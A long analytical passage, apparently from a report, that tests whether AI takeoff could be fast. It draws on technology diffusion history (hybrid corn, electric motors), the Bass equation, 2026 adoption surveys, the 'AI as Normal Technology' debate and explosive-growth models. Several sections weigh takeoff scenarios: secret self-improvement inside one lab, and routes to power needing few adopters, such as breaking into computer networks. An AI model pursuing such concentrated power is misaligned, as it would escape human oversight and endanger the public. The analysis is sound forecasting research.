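| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
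| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Southern farmers started late mostly because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's climate and pests. Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. Market density and date of entry had a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where research stations were late and private seed companies faced obstacles.

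Profit also helps explain the slopes. A 20 percent gain adds ten bushels an acre on land that used to yield 50, but only four on land that used to yield 20. Earlier yields and the amount of corn per farm account for about two-thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states. In one version of the regression, a state with twice the yield adopted hybrids about 1.6 times as fast. Griliches admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, which makes it hard to tell whether low profits or poverty slowed adoption.

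The ceilings have a similar explanation. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of the acreage because they weren't profitable on poor land without irrigation.

Hybrids kept improving while they spread, which a curve with a fixed ceiling does not account for. Looking back on this work, Griliches named their rising yields relative to older varieties and their falling price as major reasons they spread. He had used the logistic curve only as a "summary device".

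### The Bass equation

The logistic model cannot explain how adoption begins, because an adoption share that starts at zero stays at zero. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Bass (1969) assumed that some people buy a product without being influenced by earlier buyers, and he tested his model on eleven household products.

Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted, so that 1−F is the share who haven't. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* starts from the rate at which the remaining people adopt, (dF/dt)/(1−F), and sets it equal to p + qF. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt on their own. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much each existing user adds to that rate. Multiplying both sides by 1−F gives the Bass equation:

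dF/dt = (p + qF)(1−F)

To find F at any date, put everything containing F on one side and integrate from F = 0 at time zero:

(p + qF)/(1−F) = p·e^((p+q)t)

The time needed to reach any share F is therefore

t = ln[(p + qF)/(p(1−F))] / (p+q)

Adoption is fastest when (p + qF)(1−F) is largest. Setting its derivative with respect to F to zero gives F = (q−p)/(2q), and putting this share into the formula for t gives a peak at t = ln(q/p)/(p+q).

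With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, new adoptions peak after 6.2 years, when 46 percent of eventual users have the product. The share reaches 90 percent after ln(124)/0.41, or 11.8 years. These times vary widely between products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53. Reaching 90 percent takes 22 years with the lowest values of both and nine years with the highest.

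The review *Diffusion of New Products* reports that many products in many countries have followed the Bass pattern. But the model requires the number of eventual users, which is hard to estimate from early sales. *The Bass Model* defines this number to include only customers who will eventually adopt, so the equation does not describe products that never catch on.

While F is small, the number of users grows almost exponentially after the first few purchases, at a rate close to q−p, or 35 percent a year in this example. A self-improving technology with r equal to 1 would also grow exponentially, so an observer can't tell the two processes apart from the early part of a curve. In the Bass equation, the factor 1−F eventually stops the growth because no potential users remain.

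### Adopting when it pays

A *threshold model* produces an S-curve without imitation. Users differ in how much they would gain from a technology, and each adopts once the gain exceeds the cost. If a machine costs $100 a year and saves $1 an acre, farms above 100 acres buy it. If the cost falls to $50, farms between 50 and 100 acres buy it too.

Suppose firms' gains from adopting a technology follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of firms gaining between half and twice as much as the typical firm. If the cost of adopting starts at four times the typical gain and halves every year, adoption rises from 2 percent to 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent over four years. It rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because most firms' gains are near the middle of the distribution.

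The two explanations can fit the same history but imply different adoption speeds during a takeoff. If AI progress halved the cost every month, adoption in the threshold model would go from 2 to 98 percent in four months. In the Bass model, adoption would still take about 12 years to reach 90 percent unless faster progress also raised p and q. Anyone who argues that AI will spread slowly because earlier technologies did has to identify which of these mechanisms slowed them.

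Hybrid corn offers some support for both explanations. Adoption was faster where it paid better, as a threshold model would predict. But in Iowa, hybrids eventually covered all the corn acreage, so nearly every farmer stood to gain, and the switch still took years. Griliches reports that almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrids the first time. Farmers doubted the new seed, so they tried it on a small part of their land and waited for the harvest, a delay that cheaper seed would not have shortened.

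### Why electric motors took forty years

A farmer could switch corn varieties at the next planting, but a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors needed a different factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories that motors had to fit into. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

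Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. For years they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, factories used "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, and "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

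Unit drive saved energy, but more importantly, it let engineers arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, and alter one department without stopping the others.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to supply half. David's main explanation was that owners found it unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), that architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places.

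A working factory can delay the adoption of a better one. Suppose an old plant costs $80 per unit of output to run, and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric plant would cost $60 per unit to run, plus $30 per unit to cover construction. The owner keeps the old plant because $80 is less than $90. A newcomer, who would have to pay $30 per unit for construction with either design, chooses the electric one. Electrification therefore has to wait until old plants wear out or industry expands. But if the electric plant cost only $40 per unit to run, its full cost of $70 would be lower than the old plant's running cost, and the owner would have reason to replace the old plant even while it was still sound.

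The delay that David describes therefore depends on the size of the gain. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people can reply that the gain would be large enough to make old plants worthless, and that AI could also do the work of the architects and engineers. This reply answers much of David's explanation, but it doesn't address the time needed to construct new plants, which depends on materials, machinery and permits as well as design.

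When the change came, it was large. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, but it grew more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. By Devine's figures, factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 percent fewer hours of work.

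David and Wright credit this surge to motors and several other changes. Power from large central stations became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities escaped regulation by town governments. The end of mass immigration from Europe pushed up wages, and a good climate for investment made it easier to build new plants. The forty-year delay also had several causes, so it doesn't show that every technology of this importance needs forty years.

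Electric motors took about thirty years to go from under 5 percent of factory power to 78 percent. On a logistic curve, that is a slope of roughly 0.14, about a seventh of the slope for hybrid corn in Iowa. Even in the 1920s, manufacturing output grew by only about 5 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent for the whole economy in Christiano's slow takeoff.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a technology that needs a lot of reorganisation can seem to lower productivity at first. Firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count what it produces.

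A firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning the work, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the redesign is valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units, so measured productivity is a third above its low point. The official figures exaggerate this improvement because they leave out the investment that helped to produce it. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, a path that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the *productivity J-curve*.

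*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of David's comparison between motors and computers, also gives investment in learning as one cause of the delay. It treats this investment and the wait for supporting inventions as parts of the same transition, whereas other writers had treated them as competing explanations.

The J-curve weakens any argument that AI must be useless because productivity hasn't risen yet. But a dip in productivity is also weak evidence that a boom is coming, because a technology that never raises productivity produces a dip too. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to measure how much firms spend on reorganising and check whether the firms that started earliest recover first.

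### Adoption lags in 166 countries

Corn and motors are two American cases. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags in 166 countries over two centuries for 15 technologies in transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

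Adoption lags varied widely in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, with an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variance, and differences between countries only 18 percent. The draft also reports that lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries, long before the internet. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the work to 31 technologies, including newer digital and renewable-energy ones, and found an average lag of 41 years in 139 countries.

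These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, which is much earlier than when most people there use it. The WIPO paper found that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates arrival and intensity separately, for 25 technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include how heavily people use them. For example, a household can keep increasing the number of calls it makes for decades after buying its first telephone.

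The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, so AI arrives almost immediately, and most of the delay will be in getting people to use it intensively. The average also covers many countries that were poor or far from the inventors, whereas a single-system explosion would begin in a rich country, at a company that already has the technology.

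Comin and Hobijn's equations also imply that adoption lags would shrink during a takeoff. In their model, adopting a production method costs less as the world's best methods move further ahead of it. If productivity in new methods grows at a steady rate γ, the lag is proportional to ln(1+b)/γ, where b measures barriers to adoption. If that productivity grew ten times as fast and the barriers stayed the same, the lag would be a tenth as long. Countries would still be as far behind in productivity, because the best methods would advance as much during the shorter lag as they used to during the longer one.

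That prediction comes from a cost formula that Comin and Hobijn chose partly because it allows steady long-run growth. Their data contain no period in which technology advanced ten times faster. Under the formula, market size also has no effect on when a technology arrives, although seed companies went to the largest corn markets first. So the model gives little reason to expect fast adoption during a takeoff, but it doesn't support treating a 45-year lag as fixed either.

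### What each kind of model leaves out

A diffusion model takes the technology as given. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a new production method "appears exogenously" at every instant, so nothing in the model causes it. The basic Bass equation describes a product that doesn't change as it spreads. A threshold model can include a falling cost, but it doesn't explain why the cost falls.

Self-improvement models have the opposite gap. Their growth law does not include customers, and with full automation it in effect assumes that a laboratory uses each improvement in its own research as soon as it is made.

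| | Diffusion models | Self-improvement models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity modelled | Share of potential users, or years until a technology arrives | Quality of AI software |
| Ceiling | Built in, at 100 percent or lower | None in the equation; physical limits apply eventually |
| Source of feedback | Existing users influence others (Bass); none needed in a threshold model | Better AI does more of the research |
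| Held fixed | The technology, or the path of its cost | Usually hardware; demand from users is left out |
| Data used | Acreage, sales and installed equipment, by place and year | Training efficiency, benchmark scores, research staff and compute |
| What would count against it | Adoption no faster where it pays better or where more people have already adopted | Progress that keeps slowing after AI takes over research on fixed hardware |

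The last row is easier to check for diffusion than for self-improvement, because Griliches could compare 31 states that adopted the same kind of seed at different speeds. No laboratory has yet handed all of its research to AI and then stopped adding chips, so nobody could have run the corresponding test.

Hybrid corn shows how the two processes can connect. Griliches called it "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could use the same procedure to develop strains for each region. As farmers bought more seed, more companies began breeding. In one Iowa district, the number of producers entering hybrids in the official yield test rose from five in 1935 to 50 in 1941. This feedback from adoption to research worked through money and people, since a hybrid could not develop a better one itself.

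### What the record implies for takeoff

The adoption record is most relevant to the conversion premise. In the earlier example of two firms four months apart, the leader's software was 17 times better than the follower's by month 17. If the leader then began selling a product that spread according to the Bass equation with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, about 1 percent of eventual users would have it four months later. If both coefficients were ten times higher, the share would be about 18 percent. After those four months, the follower would have caught up with the software the leader had at launch.

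This is strong evidence that a lead of a few months would not turn into control of most of the economy through ordinary sales. Buyers need to try a product before they trust it, many already own equipment that works, and each industry has its own details to work out.

The history of hybrid corn and electric motors is much weaker evidence against takeoff routes that need few adopters, and it weakens further as the number of adopters approaches one. A diffusion curve averages the decisions of many independent users, but a single army or trading firm could give a leader in AI a great deal of power or money. A company could also build its own factories instead of waiting for existing manufacturers to change, as newcomers could during electrification. It would still have to wait for construction and find buyers for what it made.

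Adoption indirectly affects the financing of compute, because AI companies pay for chips with revenue from customers and with money from investors who expect more customers. In the same Bass example, the number of users grows 2.4-fold in the second year but only about 1.5-fold in the fourth. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. For revenue to grow that fast in the fourth year, each user would have to spend about twice as much as the year before.

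Investors can cover the difference for a while. Henry Wallace founded Pioneer, the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed corn, in 1926, but it didn't distribute a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. A data centre costs far more than a breeding programme, so investors could give up sooner if sales disappoint. Their withdrawal could delay the automation of research by slowing the growth of compute, but it would be less likely to stop a software-only acceleration that had already begun.

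None of these studies provides much evidence about the returns premise. The slow spread of electrification over decades, for example, is compatible with an r of either 0.5 or 2 inside an AI laboratory.

A laboratory's staff must adopt AI before it can speed up their research, so diffusion has some bearing on the automation premise. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026. If that share followed a logistic curve, it would pass 90 percent within about another six months and then level off. The steep rise could come from more staff using AI for more tasks, with little change in the pace of discovery. The later flattening would not mean that progress was slowing.

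## AI as Normal Technology and the adoption of generative AI since 2022

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has been in wide use since late 2022, long enough to check whether it is spreading as slowly as electric motors did. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is the best-known argument for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. Most of their argument is about what happens after an AI system leaves the laboratory, so that part doesn't depend on how fast AI improves inside one.

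### Four stages with their own speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to organisations, habits and laws. A better method has little economic effect until it has gone through the other three stages.

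Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe these when they suspect sepsis, so the input made the tool look more accurate in testing but didn't help it warn doctors who had not yet suspected sepsis.

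Later stages can also hold back earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to learn chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because companies could safely expand their driving only a little each round. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm.

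Suppose developers take a month to improve a hospital tool, and doctors then need a year to find out what is wrong with the new version. If AI makes the developers ten times faster, each round takes 12.1 months instead of 13, so the tool improves only 7 percent faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement. They accept that it might bring unbounded speed-ups in AI methods, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They also doubt that more research reliably produces more progress, because AI researchers have tended to concentrate on popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. Automated researchers with shared blind spots could make this problem worse.

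Narayanan and Kapoor were more explicit in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They don't think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement "is achieved". They must mean something stronger than the existing feedback, since they point out in their original essay that AI development relies heavily on AI. But the guide sets no threshold for recursive self-improvement, so it is hard to know what would count as achieving it.

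### Companies that adopt their own tools

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, responded to *AI as Normal Technology* in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. For example, a hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients without telling anyone.

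The two sides also disagree on how many doctors use chatbots in clinical work. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The figures could both be right only if the surveys covered different kinds of doctors or different uses.

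The most important reply concerns AI laboratories, which AI Futures Project lists with governments and armed forces as the groups that matter most in its scenario. Laboratories face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI, so nothing in particular stops them from using a new model as soon as it works. Anthropic describes this kind of adoption among its own staff, who wrote everything themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could edit whole files.

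An AI laboratory also has to learn from use, but its own staff can test its research tools. If developers take four weeks to improve a tool and colleagues take one week to test it, making development ten times faster cuts each round from 5 weeks to 1.4. The tool then improves about 3.6 times as fast, compared with 1.07 times for the hospital tool. The feedback loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore limits AI for AI research much less than it limits AI for medicine.

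AI Futures Project also expects capable AI to be easy to adopt. An older prediction tool needed its own software, training sessions and a budget, but people can consult a language model much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. A good enough agent might also help fit itself into a firm, for example by connecting old databases or rewriting procedures. But it couldn't take legal responsibility for mistakes or decide for managers how much to trust it.

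Their other reply is that the loops are slow because today's AI needs so much data. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so two decades can't be a fundamental limit. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar point to Narayanan in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, asking whether AI could learn a skill where data is easy to collect and apply it elsewhere. Narayanan thought AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations. If Cotra is right, each firm would need far less time to train its AI. But even a very fast learner has to wait for some results, such as whether patients in a drug trial are still alive after two years.

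### What the two sides have conceded

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with three AI 2027 authors. The statement depends on a definition of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

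The AI 2027 team conceded that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. They expect that automating part of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts become the bottleneck. They also expect firms to hand over tasks gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

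Both sides predicted the slow adoption seen in 2026, so it does little to decide between them. High test scores don't help much either, because both sides thought AI might outscore experts on all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028. They still disagree about whether a laboratory could build strong AGI largely by itself. According to the essay *Lab vs. Life*, one side expects superintelligence to come from relative isolation, while the other expects progress to depend on repeated contact with real use.

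In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged mounting evidence of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They also distinguished AI's effect on jobs from its use by attackers, which matters for the conversion premise. Their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, but an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI, so they rely on society's defences against that danger. They had already left military AI out of their original essay because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics.

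The strongest argument in "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't cover the routes to power that need the fewest adopters. If a leading project used its AI to break into computer networks, the outcome would depend on how well others could defend them. The journalist Derek Thompson takes a similar position. He largely accepts the paper's argument about jobs but rejects its reassurance about risks.

### How many people and firms use AI

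Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on a Census Bureau survey of American firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

Two other groups studied GitHub, where programmers store and share code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects for the traces that coding agents tend to leave. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (small units of a program) in the Python programming language.

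| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms that use AI in at least one business function | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% |
| *Agentic Much?* | GitHub projects with coding agents, February 2026 | 22–29% |
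| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions in the US that AI wrote | 29% |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, only 10 percent of firms use it, but that one firm employs 91 percent of the workers. Weighting by employees still leaves a wide gap, between 32 and 69 percent. The surveys asked different people different questions, and executives who answer a survey about AI may work at firms that use it more than most.

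Changes within one survey are more reliable. The firms in the Census survey expected use to reach 22 percent within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that rise implies a slope of about 0.38 a year, close to the slope for hybrid corn in Tennessee. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent of firms would take almost 12 years. The comparison is rough, because rounding alone could put the true slope anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5.

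Coding agents have spread much faster. They became a distinct kind of tool only in the first half of 2025, and by February 2026 about a quarter of the GitHub projects were using them. But programmers are probably among the easiest people to persuade, because they can try an agent in an afternoon and undo whatever it breaks. The figure also doesn't measure how much of each project's code the agents wrote.

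### Rapid growth in users and revenue

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this shows only how quickly curious people will try a free product. ChatGPT had apparently grown to just 200 million users a year later, and almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. AI Futures Project responds that people can use a technology briefly for something important, and that the amount they will pay for AI has grown extremely quickly.

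Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than user counts, since customers have to think the product is worth paying for. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). This was about 3.3-fold growth, roughly as fast as that of the world's stock of AI chips. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. The same month, a source cited by Reuters put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion.

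Together the two companies were taking in a little over $100 billion a year. Even if all of it came from American customers, that would be only about a third of one percent of US output, which is around $30 trillion. AI revenue can therefore multiply several times before it has much effect on economic statistics, although customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it.

### Why wide use has produced little measured output

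Most people who use AI at work don't use it for long. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. In a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That study's estimates imply that workers are about 25 percent more productive while using AI. If all staff used AI as much as the executives and had the same productivity gain, total output would rise by about 1 percent.

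That is consistent with what the executives reported. Nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. Few executives can measure a 1 percent gain among all the other changes in a business, so those who reported no effect may often have had one too small to notice.

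Firms also tend to use AI for only part of what they do. In the Census survey, 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had done little more than buy subscriptions. They think any productivity gains may take time to show up as revenue. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, add that firms may initially use some of the gains to adapt to AI, work that statisticians measure poorly. This is the J-curve argument again, and it has the same weakness when used as evidence.

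*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. This suggests that the benefits weren't reaching many new firms, though a yes-or-no question can't detect growing gains at firms that had already answered yes.

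The best evidence on what happens after adoption comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of which AI tools they had, and compared those who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

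The gains were much smaller at later stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total use didn't rise. People have limited time for apps, so a new app may take users from existing ones.

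Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Developers may start using an agent just as they begin an ambitious project, which would exaggerate the agent's effect. AI may also split the same work into more commits, and releases might catch up later. But the gap between 180 and 30 percent is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that elasticity, equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, the formula used earlier for compute and labour implies that adding AI effort can increase output by at most 26 percent. Their weights may differ, but the example shows how a huge increase in one kind of work can add little to the finished product.

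Measurements could also understate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) ran a new experiment on how much AI speeds up developers, but judged the results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the experiment probably left out many of those who gained most. The method also measured time poorly for developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks the speed-up was probably larger in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it bases this partly on what developers said in conversation.

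### What slow adoption can reveal about AI laboratories

Most of the obstacles in these surveys hardly affect an AI company's own research, because the company doesn't have to persuade a sceptical buyer, wait for a medical regulator, or ask another firm to change its procedures. Citadel Securities, in a piece quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), warned against treating AI's potential for self-improvement as a forecast of how fast firms will deploy it. By the same reasoning, low use of AI among accountants is very weak evidence about how fast AI can improve training algorithms.

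The evidence would be stronger if firms were limiting their use of AI because staff have to find and correct its mistakes. Unreliable AI would slow research too, and OpenAI's staff often had to step in on their agents' longer tasks. Surveys could test this by asking firms why they don't use more AI. Complaints about liability or old software would have little bearing on laboratories, but repeated complaints about the same errors from one generation of models to the next would count against the automation premise.

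Slow adoption would also matter if laboratories couldn't improve their models without data from outside users. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly AI gets better at research when a company keeps its models private with how quickly it does when the company sells them widely. If private models fell behind, a secret intelligence explosion would be much less likely, and the pace of adoption would limit the pace of self-improvement. But if a company's own staff provided enough feedback, it could keep improving its research tools even if hospitals and factories had not yet adopted AI.

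The programming study is more relevant to laboratories than any of the surveys, because the developers it studied had already adopted AI. They still released only 30 percent more software. Anthropic's staff have met a similar bottleneck in reviewing code, so the study is a good reason to doubt that producing more code would increase research by a similar amount. But this limit holds only while people have to do part of the work. The study can't show what would happen if AI also took over reviewing code, choosing experiments and deciding which results to pursue.

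A laboratory could run the same kind of study on itself, tracking each stage of research from code to experiments to the improvements that go into the next model. If AI led most of the work at every stage and the number of useful improvements still rose by only about 30 percent, the automation premise would be doubtful even at a company that had fully adopted AI.

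## Models that join self-improvement to the wider economy

An AI company sells its systems, buys chips with the money, and uses the chips to build better systems. Models of technology adoption and models of self-improvement each leave out part of this cycle. Several groups of economists have built models that include more of it, which can be used to examine whether a self-improvement loop could accelerate without customers, and what follows if it can't.

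### The work that remains for people

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled automation as machines gradually taking over the tasks that produce an economy's output. They focused on tasks that are complements, so even if machines do the automated tasks in any quantity, the remaining tasks still limit output. If people do every task at the start and only a share h of them later, output can rise at most by a factor of

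h^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 4 when people do half of the tasks and 100 when they do a tenth. Tadepalli's sixfold limit for half-automated research follows from the same formula with σ at 0.61.

The limit rises as automation continues. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, the limit rises by about 2 percent a year, which is an ordinary growth rate for a rich country. Automation can therefore go on for a very long time without growth accelerating. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive in the twentieth century, but they shrank as a share of rich economies as spending shifted to work that machines did badly.

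Growth speeds up only if machines take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. Suppose the share left to people halves in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The limit quadruples each time, and after 20 years people have no tasks left and the limit disappears. In this model, growth depends less on whether AI can do most tasks than on how quickly it learns the rest.

### How two weak loops can sustain each other

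Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which software, hardware and other sectors each have their own research, and progress in one sector can help research in another. Higher output also pays for more research and more computing power. They call growth "explosive" when it is faster than exponential, and derive a condition for it that accounts for all these links.

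The condition uses a table of elasticities. This invented example has two sectors, and "progress" means the amount of improvement per year.

| | Effect on software progress | Effect on hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent better software | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| 1 percent better hardware | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Neither software nor hardware can sustain an acceleration alone. If hardware stays fixed, a 1 percent improvement in software raises software's yearly gain by only 0.8 percent, so its growth rate falls. Hardware's growth rate falls even faster if software stays fixed.

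If software improves by 1 percent and hardware by 0.6 percent, software progress rises by 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 percent and hardware progress by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66 percent. Each increase is 1.1 times the original improvement in the same area. This multiple is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table, the largest factor by which the table can scale a combination of improvements without changing their proportions. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

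With two sectors, a shortcut is to compare the product of their shortfalls with the product of their cross-links. Software falls short of sustaining itself by 0.2 and hardware by 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. The two cross-links, 0.5 and 0.3, multiply to 0.15. The pair accelerates because 0.15 is larger.

Growth accelerates slowly at first. If the first doubling of software takes a year and the two sectors are already growing in step, the first ten doublings take about eight years and the eleventh takes seven months. If hardware stayed fixed, the first ten would take 20 years and the eleventh would take four years. The solution to the two-sector equations reaches infinity after about 19 years, so even with an eigenvalue above 1, it can take a long time to get there.

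### Why 13 percent automation could be enough, or far too little

The condition gives a surprisingly low threshold when combined with estimates of past returns to research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth becomes explosive if AI does just 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would double the economy's steady growth rate. Hardware research matters most because it has had much weaker diminishing returns than other sectors. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

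These figures depend on setting σ to 1, which removes the limit that Aghion and his co-authors described. If AI does 13 percent of all tasks and σ is 1, a millionfold increase in AI workers raises output about sixfold, and further increases keep raising it. If σ is 0.5 instead, no number of AI workers can raise output more than 32 percent above its level before automation. The 13 percent figure therefore does not predict what will happen when AI reaches that share of work. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks an important feature of AI's economics, but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

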